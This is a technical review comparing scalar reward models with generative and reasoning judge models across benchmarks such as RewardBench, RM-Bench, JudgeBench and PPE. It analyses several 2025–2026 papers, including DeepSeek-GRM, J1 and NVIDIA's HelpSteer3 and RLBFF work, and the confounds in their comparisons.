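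The reasoning judges also had 32 votes on each item. An appendix to the paper gives the accuracy of single judgments. After UltraFeedback training, a single STaR-DPO judgment scored between 78.3 and 79.2 per cent on RewardBench, depending on the round, about the same as the answer-only judge's 78.9. Voting added three points or slightly more, which accounts for the reasoning judge's entire lead. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, single judgments were right at most 72.1 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the non-reasoning models. After UltraInteract training, single judgments scored 73.1 to 76.3 per cent on RewardBench as a whole, no better than the untrained model. Voting is an advantage of judges, but here it requires 32 written explanations per item.

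The answer-only judge helps separate the effect of the generative format from the effect of reasoning. After UltraInteract training, it beat the Bradley-Terry model by more than 20 points in the Reasoning category. Reasoning with votes added another 16.4 points, so more than half of the largest gap in the paper appeared without written reasoning.

It is less clear which part of the format helps. Reading both answers together can't be enough, because PairRM does that too and did worse on RewardBench. The output layer may not make the difference either, since Razin and colleagues report that their main conclusions about scalar models also hold for judges that score each answer by the probability of "Yes".

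Written reasoning doesn't prevent overfitting either. Mahan and colleagues trained another judge, the Rationalizer, on explanations from a model that already knew the right verdict. Over three rounds on UltraInteract, its accuracy on held-out pairs rose from 85.1 to 90.8 per cent while its RewardBench score fell from 68.6 to 58.2. A judge trained on UltraFeedback entirely with GPT-4's explanations scored 70.5 on RewardBench, less than the untrained model. They suspect that these explanations were too unlike Llama's own writing, so the judge could learn to imitate them on familiar problems but wrote something different on new ones.

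This may be right, but some of the paper's details don't fit it. In one run, the first round used explanations written by the 70-billion-parameter Llama, and later rounds used the judge's own. The RewardBench score fell from 77.1 after the first round to 63.4 after the last, so the drop came in the rounds that used the judge's own explanations. The appendix also lists a learning rate for the Rationalizer twenty times that of the other models, which could cause overfitting by itself.

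### Later tests on unfamiliar data

In three papers from 2025, researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct both ways and tested the resulting models on benchmarks unlike the training data. *GRAM* compares a scalar model with an answer-only judge. *Think-RM* (Hong, Yu and colleagues, 2025) compares a scalar model with judges that write short or long explanations. *GRAM-R²* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2025) compares a scalar model, an answer-only judge and a reasoning judge.

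| Paper | Labelled pairs | Benchmark | Scalar model | Answer-only judge | Reasoning judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang, Gan and colleagues | 400,000 | RewardBench | 74.1 | 80.0 | – |
| Hong and colleagues | 6,000 | RewardBench | 78.1 | – | 78.3 to 80.8 (short), 86.4 (long) |
| Hong and colleagues | 6,000 | RM-Bench | 68.3 | – | 67.5 to 67.8 (short), 75.1 (long) |
| Wang, Mu and colleagues | 1 million | RM-Bench | 76.0 | 79.2 | 85.7 |
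| Wang, Mu and colleagues | 1 million | JudgeBench | 74.4 | 76.9 | 81.0 |

Wang, Gan and colleagues found the same pattern as Mahan and colleagues without using reasoning or voting. Their scalar model scored 69.3 per cent on 1,000 held-out pairs, compared with 66.8 per cent for the judge, but the judge scored higher in all four RewardBench categories. A 3-billion-parameter Llama gave similar results. *RRC* (2026) also reports that a 3-billion-parameter judge ranks answers better than a scalar model trained on the same data, though most of that lead disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for reinforcement learning.

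Wang, Gan and colleagues suggest that scalar models overfit more easily than judges. A judge must process two answers and a set of instructions in one text, which makes the training task harder and shortcuts less useful. If that is the reason, other measures against overfitting should also help scalar models. When they added an ordinary language-modelling loss to the scalar model's training, its RewardBench score rose from 74.1 to 77.4, closing more than half of the gap. But the same change slightly lowered the score of the 3-billion-parameter scalar model.

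Short explanations helped little in Hong and colleagues' experiments. The judges that wrote them gained on RewardBench mainly in Safety, where they scored 85.1 and 88.0 per cent against the scalar model's 76.4. The scalar model did better in Reasoning, with 80.7 per cent against the judges' 73.2 and 76.3. Taking 16 votes added at most about one point on either benchmark, much less than Mahan and colleagues gained from 32 votes.

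Long explanations made a much bigger difference. On RewardBench they averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 113 and 453 for the two kinds of short explanation. On RM-Bench's mathematics items, the long-reasoning judge scored 72.3 per cent and the scalar model 59.5. The judge also led on held-out pairs, by 81.5 to 75.6, perhaps because 6,000 pairs are too few for a scalar model to learn from. However, the judge was first trained to imitate the reasoning of QwQ-32B, a reasoning model four times its size, while the scalar model was trained only on the labels, so part of the gain presumably comes from QwQ-32B.

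Wang, Mu and colleagues' results best indicate where reasoning helps. On RM-Bench, the answer-only judge beat the scalar model by 2 to 5 points in every domain. The reasoning judge beat the answer-only judge by a further 8.7 points in mathematics, 8.1 in code and 7.6 in safety, but only 1.2 in chat. The comparison between the two judges is again not fully matched, because the reasoning judge also learned from 1.5 million unlabelled examples and from explanations written by a 14-billion-parameter model.

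Their JudgeBench results are harder to trust. The answer-only judge leads the scalar model by 2.5 points, which is a small margin on a benchmark of 350 items. Even the 3-billion-parameter scalar model scored 86.0 per cent in Knowledge, where the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 scored 59.1. A model that small can hardly contain more knowledge than DeepSeek-R1, so contamination or some accidental clue is a more likely explanation.

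Hong and colleagues trained their judge on explanations from QwQ-32B, and Wang, Mu and colleagues trained theirs on explanations from a model that had been given the correct verdict beforehand. Both judges still did well on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is also evidence against the idea that judges generalise badly when trained on another model's explanations.

### A judge trained with the Bradley-Terry likelihood

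Feng, He and colleagues (2026) found in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling* that judges can do much worse than scalar models even on familiar kinds of data. They trained models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on three tasks and allowed one judgment per prompt, without voting. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in which they raised any score below 50 to 50.

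| Model | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Instruction following | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry model | 67.4 | 63.4 | 80.4 |
| Answer-only judge | 67.1 | 50.0 | 71.9 |
| Pairwise reasoning judge, ordinary reinforcement learning | 65.3 | 53.4 | 50.2 |
| Reasoning judge, Bradley-Terry likelihood | 72.2 | 65.2 | 84.2 |

The pairwise judge did no better than chance in mathematics, so it failed to learn the task, or perhaps the output format. Feng and colleagues gave it no example judgments to imitate before reinforcement learning, but that can't be the whole explanation. RM-R1, a released 7-billion-parameter judge that had learned from such examples, scored only 55.9 per cent in mathematics even after further training on the same data.

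Feng and colleagues blame the reward, which, unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, gives every pair the same weight. Their own judge writes an explanation for one answer at a time and then gives the probability of "Yes" to a question such as whether the answer is good. If p(A) and p(B) are these probabilities, averaged over possible explanations, the judge prefers A with probability

p(A) / (p(A) + p(B)).

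This is the original Bradley-Terry formula, with the probability of "Yes" as an answer's strength. Training maximises the probability of the labelled outcomes under this formula, so misjudged pairs again receive more weight. When Feng and colleagues removed that weight from a 3-billion-parameter version, its accuracy in mathematics fell from 81.6 to 62.1 per cent. The full method beat the scalar model on all three tasks, although its 1.8-point lead in instruction following is within sampling error for 784 pairs.

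Even if a judge leads in a matched test, the best available judge of this size also may not beat the best scalar model. Wang, Wang and colleagues compared released models on seven benchmarks. Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a scalar model, averaged 68.7 per cent, and their own judge, the best with 7 billion parameters, averaged 64.8. That judge started from a weaker base, a distilled reasoning model that averaged 52.1 per cent when they prompted it to judge without further training.

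## DeepSeek's 27-billion-parameter models and agreement with human votes

In April 2025, Liu, Wang and colleagues at the Chinese company DeepSeek published a matched comparison of larger models, all built on Gemma-2-27B. This open Google model has more than three times as many parameters as the Llama that Mahan and colleagues used. DeepSeek-BTRM-27B is an ordinary scalar model, DeepSeek-PairRM-27B follows the PairRM design that Mahan and colleagues also tested, and CLoud-Gemma-2-27B is the critique-writing hybrid of Ankner and colleagues. An ordinary judge, labelled LLM-as-a-Judge, writes a critique and names the better answer. DeepSeek-GRM-27B is the generative judge that the paper introduces.

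All the models share the same base model, and the others were trained on as much of GRM's data as their format allowed. BTRM and GRM both trained on 237,000 preference examples, but GRM had more training overall because it was first fine-tuned on more than a million other examples. These included written judgments, which a scalar head can't learn from.

### Principles, critiques and filtered votes

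In the first stage of GRM's training, the researchers sampled several judgments for each labelled prompt. They threw out judgments whose scores contradicted the label. They also threw out prompts that every judgment got right, because these were too easy to teach the model anything. For some samples, they added a hint that revealed the best answer. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning, using the +1 or −1 reward described earlier.

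GRM first writes weighted principles suited to the request, such as correctness and readability for code, then critiques and scores the answers. A version trained without principles scored about two points lower on average.

For voting, GRM judges the same answers 32 times in shuffled order, and a program adds up the scores. Some of those judgments will be poor, so the researchers trained a second model, MetaRM, to predict whether a judgment's ranking matches the label. MetaRM rates all 32 judgments, and only the 16 it rates highest count. In an invented example, four judgments give answers A and B scores of 7 and 6, 8 and 6, 3 and 9, and 5 and 8. B wins by 29 to 23. If MetaRM rates the last two judgments lowest, only the first two count and A wins by 15 to 12. MetaRM is a scalar model, though trained on right-or-wrong labels, so GRM's best results depend on both generative and scalar models.

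| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human votes | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTRM (scalar) | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| PairRM | 87.1 | 65.8 | 64.8 | 58.2 | 69.0 |
| CLoud (hybrid) | 82.0 | 67.1 | 62.4 | 63.4 | 68.7 |
| LLM-as-a-Judge | 83.4 | 64.2 | 58.8 | 64.8 | 67.8 |
| GRM before reinforcement learning | 84.5 | 64.1 | 59.6 | 67.0 | 68.8 |
| GRM, one judgment | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
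| GRM, 32 votes | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | about 69.8 | 71.0 |
| GRM, 32 votes with MetaRM | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

The scalar model, BTRM, outscores single GRM judgments on both halves of PPE, by 3.6 points on human votes and 6.9 on correctness, but trails them by 4.3 points on RewardBench and 11.1 on RMB. Even with 32 filtered votes, GRM scores below BTRM on both halves of PPE.

A single GRM judgment scores little more than a point higher than BTRM on average, and that lead depends on how the benchmarks are weighted. Without RMB, BTRM would lead by 2.1 points. If PPE counted as one benchmark instead of two, GRM would lead by 3.4. GRM with MetaRM stays ahead under all these weightings, but it needs 32 written judgments for each item.

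Liu, Wang and colleagues take the uneven results as a sign that scalar models are biased towards particular domains. GRM could be called biased on the same grounds, since its single judgments scored below BTRM, PairRM and CLoud on both halves of PPE.

### Why GRM has two RewardBench scores

Later papers give GRM's RewardBench score as either 86.0 or 88.5. Both figures are in DeepSeek's main table, which uses the same model name for the single-judgment score (86.0) and the 32-vote score (88.5). *CE-RM* (Hu, He and colleagues, 2026) quotes the single-judgment score. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) quotes the 32-vote score without mentioning the votes, though its table labels the voted results of another judge, J1. The 2.5-point difference is more than half of GRM's single-judgment lead over BTRM on RewardBench.

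The Skywork table also gives GRM 69.0 on RMB, which is its score for a single judgment. GRM's published 32-vote average of 71.0 is only possible if its 32-vote RMB score was about 69.8, the figure used above.

### The scalar model's lead in correctness

Programming accounts for more than half of BTRM's lead over single GRM judgments on the correctness pairs. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) lists both models' scores by subject. BTRM was right on 68.8 per cent of the programming pairs and GRM on 50.1 per cent, no better than guessing. In the other four subjects, BTRM led by 1.2 to 6.2 percentage points.

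Voting with MetaRM lifted GRM's programming score only to 50.8, but it brought GRM's average over the other four subjects to 66.4, compared with BTRM's 66.2. The remaining gap in correctness therefore comes entirely from programming.

BTRM may not be checking the code at all. The verbosity baseline scores only 31 per cent on these pairs, so always choosing the shorter answer would be right on about 69 per cent, almost exactly BTRM's score. A learned preference for short programs could therefore produce this result, but we can't tell from the scores alone whether BTRM has one.

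### Human votes and correct answers

Across a wider set of models, the two halves of PPE separate the designs differently. J1-Llama-70B is a reasoning judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained from Llama-3.3-70B by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-R1 is a general reasoning model, and the distilled Llama learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. All scores are for single judgments.

| Model | Design | Human votes | Correctness |
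|---|---|---|---|
| INF-ORM-Llama3.1-70B | Scalar | 64.2 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-BTRM-27B | Scalar | 68.3 | 66.7 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted judge | 67.7 | 67.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Prompted judge | 65.9 | 65.7 |
| R1-distilled Llama 70B | Prompted judge that reasons at length | 66.1 | 71.1 |
| J1-Llama-70B | Reasoning judge | 66.3 | 72.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Prompted judge that reasons at length | 68.0 | 76.5 |

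The models' scores differ by at most about four points on the human-vote half of PPE, where a scalar model ranks first. They differ by up to twelve points on the correctness half, where the three models that reason at length take the top three places. INF-ORM scored 95.1 on RewardBench, against BTRM's 81.7, but ranks last on both halves of PPE, so a scalar model's RewardBench score is a poor guide to its PPE score.

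J1's training raised Llama's accuracy by 7.2 points on correctness and 0.4 on votes. Part of this difference may come from the training data. Whitehouse and colleagues used 22,000 synthetic pairs and no human votes. About 5,000 of the pairs contained a correct and a wrong solution to a problem from MATH, the source of PPE's mathematics items, and J1's largest gain, 12.9 points, was in mathematics. But it also gained between 4.7 and 6.9 points in each of the other four subjects. The distilled Llama, which had no training as a judge, also gained more on correctness (5.4 points) than on votes (0.2).

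The pattern doesn't hold for the smaller J1. Training Llama-3.1-8B in the same way added 4.5 points on correctness and 3.9 on votes. That model had plenty of room to improve on votes because it started at 56.4 per cent, below the 59.8 that Frick and colleagues report for choosing the longer answer. The 70-billion-parameter Llama started at 65.9, and few models get far beyond that.

Whitehouse and colleagues also write that J1 does better than R1 on tasks without checkable answers. It does in some RewardBench categories, but R1 scores 1.7 points higher on PPE's human votes.

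### What a judge gains by solving the problem first

GPT-4o's correctness score is 67.1 in the Skywork table but 57.6 in DeepSeek's and J1's. The prompt is the likely cause. Frick and colleagues found that GPT-4o agreed with 67.7 per cent of human votes when they used the Arena-Hard prompt, which tells the judge to write its own answer first, and with 67.1 per cent when they used the Alpaca prompt. The Skywork table lists the Arena-Hard vote score, and the other two list the Alpaca one. If the prompt does explain the difference, switching from Alpaca to Arena-Hard raised GPT-4o's agreement with votes by 0.6 points and its correctness score by 9.5.

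With the Arena-Hard prompt, Claude 3.5's accuracy rose from 63 to 86 per cent in mathematics and from 66 to 81 in general knowledge, but only from 52 to 54 in programming and from 57 to 58 in instruction following. These scores suggest that working out its own answer helps a judge when it can look for the candidate with the same final answer, but that writing its own program helps much less in finding a bug in another.

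Frick and colleagues also break the votes down by type of prompt, which allows a further test. The table gives the change in agreement with voters, in percentage points, when the judge used the Arena-Hard prompt instead of the Alpaca prompt.

| Judge | All votes | Mathematics prompts | Easy prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +0.6 | +4.4 | −1.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +2.0 | +5.1 | 0.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | +3.7 | +6.5 | +2.1 |
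| Llama-3.1-70B | −1.0 | +3.8 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (002) | −0.4 | +2.4 | +1.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (002) | −2.0 | +1.9 | −5.9 |

All six judges agreed with voters more often on mathematics prompts. On easy prompts, agreement fell slightly on average. The two judging prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, but it suggests that the kind of question matters more than whether the label is a vote or a known answer. Only about one in six prompts in the vote set is mathematical, which helps explain why the overall effect is so small.

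Voters also reward qualities, such as length, that a judge won't detect by reasoning about correctness. Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, a scalar model, was the most accurate model on pairs where voters had preferred the shorter answer, at 62.7 per cent. Over all the votes its accuracy was 59.3 per cent, slightly below the baseline that always prefers the longer answer. Giving less weight to length evidently reduced its overall agreement with voters. Similarly, a careful judge will sometimes reject an answer that a voter liked but did not check.

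An 8-billion-parameter scalar model in the Skywork-Reward-V2 series scored 75.1 on correctness and 70.6 on agreement with human votes, so a model can score high on correctness without long reasoning.

### Results from 2026

Hu and colleagues report that much smaller judges can now do well on the correctness pairs. Their CE-RM-4B, built on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, writes its criteria from the user's request alone. It then uses those criteria to score each answer separately, from 0 to 10 in half-points. It was right on 69.7 per cent of pairs with one evaluation per answer, 73.1 per cent with the average of two and 75.0 per cent with the average of four. J1-Llama-70B scored 72.9 per cent with a single pairwise judgment and 73.7 per cent with 32 votes.

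Some of the improvement from averaging may come from breaking ties. The pointwise version of J1-Llama-70B gave both answers the same score on 13.7 per cent of pairs, and Whitehouse and colleagues counted these ties as errors. That produced the score of 65.0 that Hu and colleagues list, far below the pairwise version's. With half credit for ties, it would have scored 71.9, within a point of the pairwise version.

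Training a judge to reason doesn't guarantee high accuracy. Hu and colleagues also tested other released judges on the correctness pairs. Two reasoning judges of the same size, RM-R1-Qwen-32B and RRM-32B, scored 59.3 and 67.9 per cent respectively. RISE-Judge-32B scored 55.0 per cent, despite scoring 92.7 on RewardBench.

DeepSeek reports no results for its 27-billion-parameter models on PPE's human votes. The nearest recent evidence comes from Arena, the company that runs Chatbot Arena, the source of PPE's votes. Arena trained a scalar model on millions of its users' comparisons and states that it predicts human preferences "8–10% more accurately" than judges such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The scalar model learned from this same population of voters, while the judges were only prompted, so the comparison measures the value of the data at least as much as that of the design.

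## NVIDIA's comparison on the same human preference data

In March 2025, Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA released HelpSteer3-Preference, a dataset of 40,476 pairs of answers with human labels. In a May paper, a month after DeepSeek's, they trained scalar models and generative judges on this dataset and tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. They also repeated the comparison on parts of the data, which shows whether a difference between the designs persists when the training pairs change.

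### The data and the training

The prompts are requests that real users sent to chatbots, and 17 language models wrote the answers. General requests make up 46 per cent of the pairs, programming 22 per cent, requests in 13 languages other than English 20 per cent, and science, technology, engineering and mathematics (STEM) 12 per cent. Three to five annotators compared each pair and rated the answer they preferred "slightly better", "better" or "much better" than the other. They were not allowed to use language models. The STEM annotators needed a relevant degree, and the programming annotators had worked as software engineers.

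For each pair, the researchers kept the three ratings that agreed most, and they dropped the pair if even those three differed widely. The remaining ratings agree very closely, partly because of this filtering. They also removed unsafe requests, so neither design could learn much about safety from this dataset.

The scalar models started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They learned with a scaled version of the Bradley-Terry loss,

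−m log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

where m is 1, 2 or 3 according to how strongly the annotators preferred the chosen answer.

The judges read both answers in one prompt and write an analysis. They then give each answer a helpfulness score from 1 to 5, and rank the pair from 1 (the first answer is much better) to 6 (the second is much better). In reinforcement learning, the reward is minus the total distance between these three numbers and the annotators' own. As an invented example, if the annotators' scores were 4 and 2 with a ranking of 2, and the judge gave scores of 4 and 3 with a ranking of 3, the reward would be −(0 + 1 + 1), or −2. This reward gives partial credit, unlike DeepSeek's, which is either +1 or −1. Both designs used the same prompts and answers, but the judges also learned from helpfulness scores that the scalar models were not trained on.

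### Gains in mathematics and code, but not in chat

Each cell in the table gives the scalar model's RM-Bench score, followed by the judge's score from a single judgment. The English data combine the general, STEM and programming pairs. HelpSteer2-Preference is an older NVIDIA dataset of about 9,000 pairs.

| Training data | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 73.6 → 73.7 | 82.7 → 91.4 | 66.1 → 75.0 | 91.4 → 90.6 | 78.5 → 82.7 |
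| English | 75.4 → 73.6 | 84.5 → 92.7 | 69.3 → 74.7 | 90.4 → 90.4 | 79.9 → 82.8 |
| Multilingual | 86.2 → 77.2 | 82.4 → 91.9 | 66.8 → 74.7 | 94.1 → 92.9 | 82.4 → 84.2 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.6 → 69.9 | 74.1 → 91.2 | 63.7 → 73.9 | 93.8 → 92.0 | 77.3 → 81.7 |

The judge's higher average comes entirely from mathematics and code. With each of the four sets of training data, it leads by at least 8 points in mathematics and 5 in code. In chat it ranges from level to 9 points behind, and in safety it is level or slightly behind.

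The judges' scores depend much less on the training data than the scalar models' do. In mathematics, the judges score between 91.2 and 92.7, while the scalar models range from 74.1 to 84.5. Wang and colleagues suggest that judges adapt better to a mix of data types. A simpler explanation is that the judges' mathematical skill came from the model they started from, and the preference pairs changed it very little.

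The same insensitivity to the data seems to hurt the judge in chat. The multilingual pairs produced a scalar model that is unusually little affected by length. It picked the correct answer 84.7 per cent of the time when both answers were concise, and 78.3 per cent when the wrong answer was a longer version. The English scalar model fell from 84.6 to 59.8 per cent in the same test. In the multilingual data the preferred answers were only 3.6 per cent longer than the rejected ones, against 8.7 to 19.4 per cent in the other subsets, so a model trained on them was less likely to learn to favour longer answers. The judge trained on those pairs scored only about four points higher in chat than the other HelpSteer3 judges. Its preferences may already have been firmly set, since NVIDIA's *Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1* (2025), which describes the judge's starting model, says that model was trained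 partly on human chat preferences. The chat category has only 129 prompts, so some of the nine-point fall could be sampling error, but the judge also lost nearly eight points with the HelpSteer2 data.

For programming, by contrast, the human labels were a poor guide to what the benchmarks test. A scalar model trained only on the programming pairs scored 65.5 on RM-Bench code, slightly below the one trained on all the data. The annotators had instructions to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark labels depend only on whether the program works. A judge that can work through a program doesn't have to rely on the human labels alone.

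With all the data, the judge does better than the scalar model on hard comparisons, in which the wrong answer has the more elaborate style, but the paper's figures don't show this. It reports 71.9 for the scalar model, averaged over prompts, and 71.2 for the judge, averaged over the four categories. Comparing each figure with the overall scores confirms the difference in averaging. A later NVIDIA paper gives the same scalar model 64.2, which puts the judge 7 points ahead. The multilingual scalar model's 80.0 is also too high because it is averaged over prompts, though the correct figure can hardly be lower than the judge's 75.1.

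### Same data, or best against best

The pattern on JudgeBench is less regular. The last column gives the judge's lead as a number of items out of 350, calculated from the percentages.

| Training data | Knowledge | Reasoning | Maths | Coding | All items | Judge's lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 63.0 → 71.4 | 69.4 → 73.5 | 82.1 → 87.5 | 71.4 → 76.2 | 68.9 → 75.1 | +22 |
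| English | 70.8 → 67.5 | 76.5 → 71.4 | 82.1 → 83.9 | 66.7 → 85.7 | 73.7 → 73.4 | −1 |
| Multilingual | 66.2 → 64.9 | 71.4 → 74.5 | 82.1 → 87.5 | 59.5 → 73.8 | 69.4 → 72.3 | +10 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 66.9 → 63.6 | 69.4 → 76.5 | 82.1 → 80.4 | 54.8 → 81.0 | 68.6 → 72.0 | +12 |

Only coding improves in every row. Knowledge gets worse in three of the four, which makes sense if reasoning can't supply a fact the model lacks. The exception is the model trained on all the data, where knowledge accounts for 13 of the 22 extra items, mostly because the scalar model did unusually badly there.

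Wang and colleagues base their main conclusion on the best model of each kind. The best judge leads the best scalar model by 1.8 points on RM-Bench (84.2 against 82.4) and 1.4 on JudgeBench (75.1 against 73.7). The two best models on RM-Bench were both trained on the multilingual pairs, so that comparison also uses the same data. On JudgeBench, the best scalar model was trained on the English data and the best judge on all the data. Their scores correspond to 258 and 263 correct items, and a difference of five items is well within sampling error.

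A developer choosing between finished models should compare the best generative judge with the best Bradley-Terry model. The same-data rows are better evidence of which design is more accurate, but the judges' results on JudgeBench range from one item behind to 22 ahead, so no single row is a reliable measure of their advantage.

Voting makes the judge's lead clearer. Averaging the scores of 32 judgments added 1.3 points on RM-Bench for each of the three HelpSteer3 judges, and 3.5 to 4.0 points on JudgeBench. The best scores rose to 85.5 on RM-Bench and 78.6 on JudgeBench, where the judge got 17 more items right than the best scalar model. On JudgeBench, voting raised reasoning scores by 8 to 10 points and coding scores by 2 to 12, but changed knowledge scores by less than a point. Averaging presumably removes errors that occur in only some chains of reasoning, whereas a judge that is wrong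 about a fact tends to be wrong every time. Even one judgment takes more than a hundred times the computation of a scalar score.

### Two different starting models

The two designs started from different models. Wang and colleagues trained the scalar models from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They first tried to train a judge from it too, but got poor results. They then switched to Llama-3.3-Nemotron-Super-49B-v1, a smaller model that NVIDIA had made from the same Llama model by removing parts of it, retraining it to imitate the original, and training it further to reason. The table compares the three models trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference.

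| | Scalar model from Llama 70B | Judge from Llama 70B | Judge from Nemotron 49B |
|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench chat | 73.6 | 66.7 | 73.7 |
| RM-Bench maths | 82.7 | 70.8 | 91.4 |
| RM-Bench code | 66.1 | 61.0 | 75.0 |
| RM-Bench safety | 91.4 | 91.4 | 90.6 |
| **RM-Bench average** | **78.5** | **72.5** | **82.7** |
| **JudgeBench** | **68.9** | **53.4** | **75.1** |

With the same starting model, the scalar model scores 6 points higher than the judge on RM-Bench and more than 15 points higher on JudgeBench. Changing the judge's starting model adds 10 points on RM-Bench and almost 22 on JudgeBench, more than any gap between the designs in this paper. The experiment compares a reasoning model trained as a judge with an ordinary model trained as a scalar model, so the judge's advantage could come from either the starting model or the design.

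Whitehouse and colleagues' J1-Llama-70B also started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and improved with reinforcement learning, so the failed judge doesn't show that the model can't become a good one. J1-Llama-70B may have improved because right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems reward careful reasoning more reliably than human ratings do. The 15-point gap on JudgeBench may also be partly due to its rule on answer order.

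The paper doesn't include a scalar model built from a reasoning model, but NVIDIA released one in June 2025, *Qwen-3-Nemotron-32B-Reward*. NVIDIA trained it from Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without written reasoning, on the HelpSteer3 preferences with reasoning switched off. It scored 81.9 on RM-Bench and 72.3 on JudgeBench, about 3 points more than the Llama scalar model on each. It scored higher than the Llama model in chat (86.1 against 73.6) but well below it in mathematics (76.1 against 82.7). Starting from a reasoning model evidently isn't enough to make a scalar model good at mathematics.

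### RLBFF: a judge with the same starting model

A judge built on Qwen3-32B followed in September. *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025), short for reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback, replaced overall preferences with yes-or-no questions about particular qualities. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, extracted principles such as "accuracy of information: yes" from annotators' comments on the HelpSteer3 answers, and had to cite the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if all three annotators' comments contained something similar. That reduced 1.2 million principles to about 100,000, or 33,000 after merging the three annotators' versions.

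They trained two models on the result. Both see one answer and one principle, and both give the score

log P(Yes) − log P(No),

where P(Yes) is the probability that the model assigns to the word "Yes". The first started from Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and answers at once. Wang and colleagues call it a scalar model, but it has no Bradley-Terry loss and is closer to the answer-only judges described earlier, working pointwise. The second started from Qwen3-32B and reasons before it answers.

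| Model | Starting model | Chat | Maths | Code | Safety | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | Llama 70B | 73.6 | 82.7 | 66.1 | 91.4 | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Bradley-Terry | Qwen3-32B | 86.1 | 76.1 | 70.2 | 95.2 | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| RLBFF, no reasoning | Llama 70B | 85.3 | 81.9 | 70.4 | 96.9 | 83.6 | 76.3 |
| RLBFF, reasoning judge | Qwen3-32B | 80.4 | 92.0 | 77.0 | 95.5 | 86.2 | 81.4 |

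The two Qwen models give the best evidence about design in this line of work because they share a starting model and both learned from annotators' opinions of the HelpSteer3 answers. The judge leads by 15.9 points in mathematics and 6.8 in code, is level in safety, and trails by 5.7 in chat. This is the same pattern as in May. On JudgeBench, the judge answers 32 more items correctly, 18 of them in reasoning.

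The Qwen judge and the Qwen Bradley-Terry model still differ in their labels, because only the judge learned from principles. The two Llama models help estimate the effect of this difference. Switching from Bradley-Terry training to principles without reasoning raised the chat score by 11.7 points, safety by 5.5 and code by 4.3, but slightly lowered mathematics. If principles have a similar effect on Qwen, they can't explain the judge's lead in mathematics, and written reasoning is the likely cause. The cause of its lead in code is less certain, because principles could account for more than half of that lead.

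The RLBFF models also had an advantage on the benchmarks because the researchers chose a principle for them to apply in each category, such as "correctness of answer" in mathematics. A Bradley-Terry model gets no such guidance. When the researchers gave the Llama version the principle "accuracy of information" for every category, its JudgeBench score fell from 76.3 to 70.9, a loss of 19 items. The reasoning judge's lead over the Llama version with category-specific principles was 18 items.

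Some of the principles are hard to explain by the content of their categories. For JudgeBench's reasoning items, which are mostly logic puzzles, Wang and colleagues chose "ethical compliance". They say the principles are those that best describe each category, but they seem to have picked this one because it scored best on the benchmark itself. If so, the RLBFF models' JudgeBench scores somewhat overestimate how well they would do on new questions.

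### Why published judges did badly on JudgeBench

Wang and colleagues also tested three reasoning judges that other groups had released in 2025. The table gives the judges' results in order of model size, with scalar models for comparison. The 8-billion-parameter scalar model is a small version that Wang and colleagues trained from Llama 3.1.

| Model | Design | Parameters | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
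|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardAnything | Reasoning judge | 8 billion | 83.1 | 62.6 |
| Bradley-Terry, Llama 3.1 | Scalar | 8 billion | 71.4 | 62.9 |
| R3 | Reasoning judge | 14 billion | 84.9 | 60.9 |
| RM-R1 | Reasoning judge | 32 billion | 83.9 | 66.0 |
| Bradley-Terry, Qwen3 | Scalar | 32 billion | 81.9 | 72.3 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | Scalar | 70 billion | 70.7 | 66.9 |

All three judges beat every scalar model in this comparison on RM-Bench, but on JudgeBench they all score below Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, the weakest of the paper's 70-billion-parameter scalar models. Size explains part of the JudgeBench gap, since RewardAnything matches the scalar model of its own size there and beats it by 12 points on RM-Bench. Size doesn't explain the other two judges' JudgeBench scores, because R3 scores below a smaller scalar model and RM-R1 scores below one of equal size.

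Another part of the RLBFF judge's lead over the pairwise judges comes from their inconsistency when the order of the answers changes. RewardAnything picked the correct answer in 77.1 per cent of pairs when that answer came first and in 65.1 per cent when it came second, but was right in both orders for only 62.6 per cent. If each verdict counted separately, its score would be about 71 per cent, higher than the 68.9 per cent of the 70-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model trained on all of HelpSteer3-Preference. The RLBFF judge avoids this problem because it scores each answer alone.

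Consistency doesn't help the reasoning judge on a third benchmark, PrincipleBench, which Wang and colleagues built from 487 pairs of HelpSteer3 answers. In each pair, all three annotators agreed that one answer satisfied a principle, such as clarity or avoiding repetition, and that the other did not. The reasoning judge scored 83.8 per cent, below the Bradley-Terry model (89.5) and the RLBFF model without reasoning (91.6). The published judges scored between 67 and 74.

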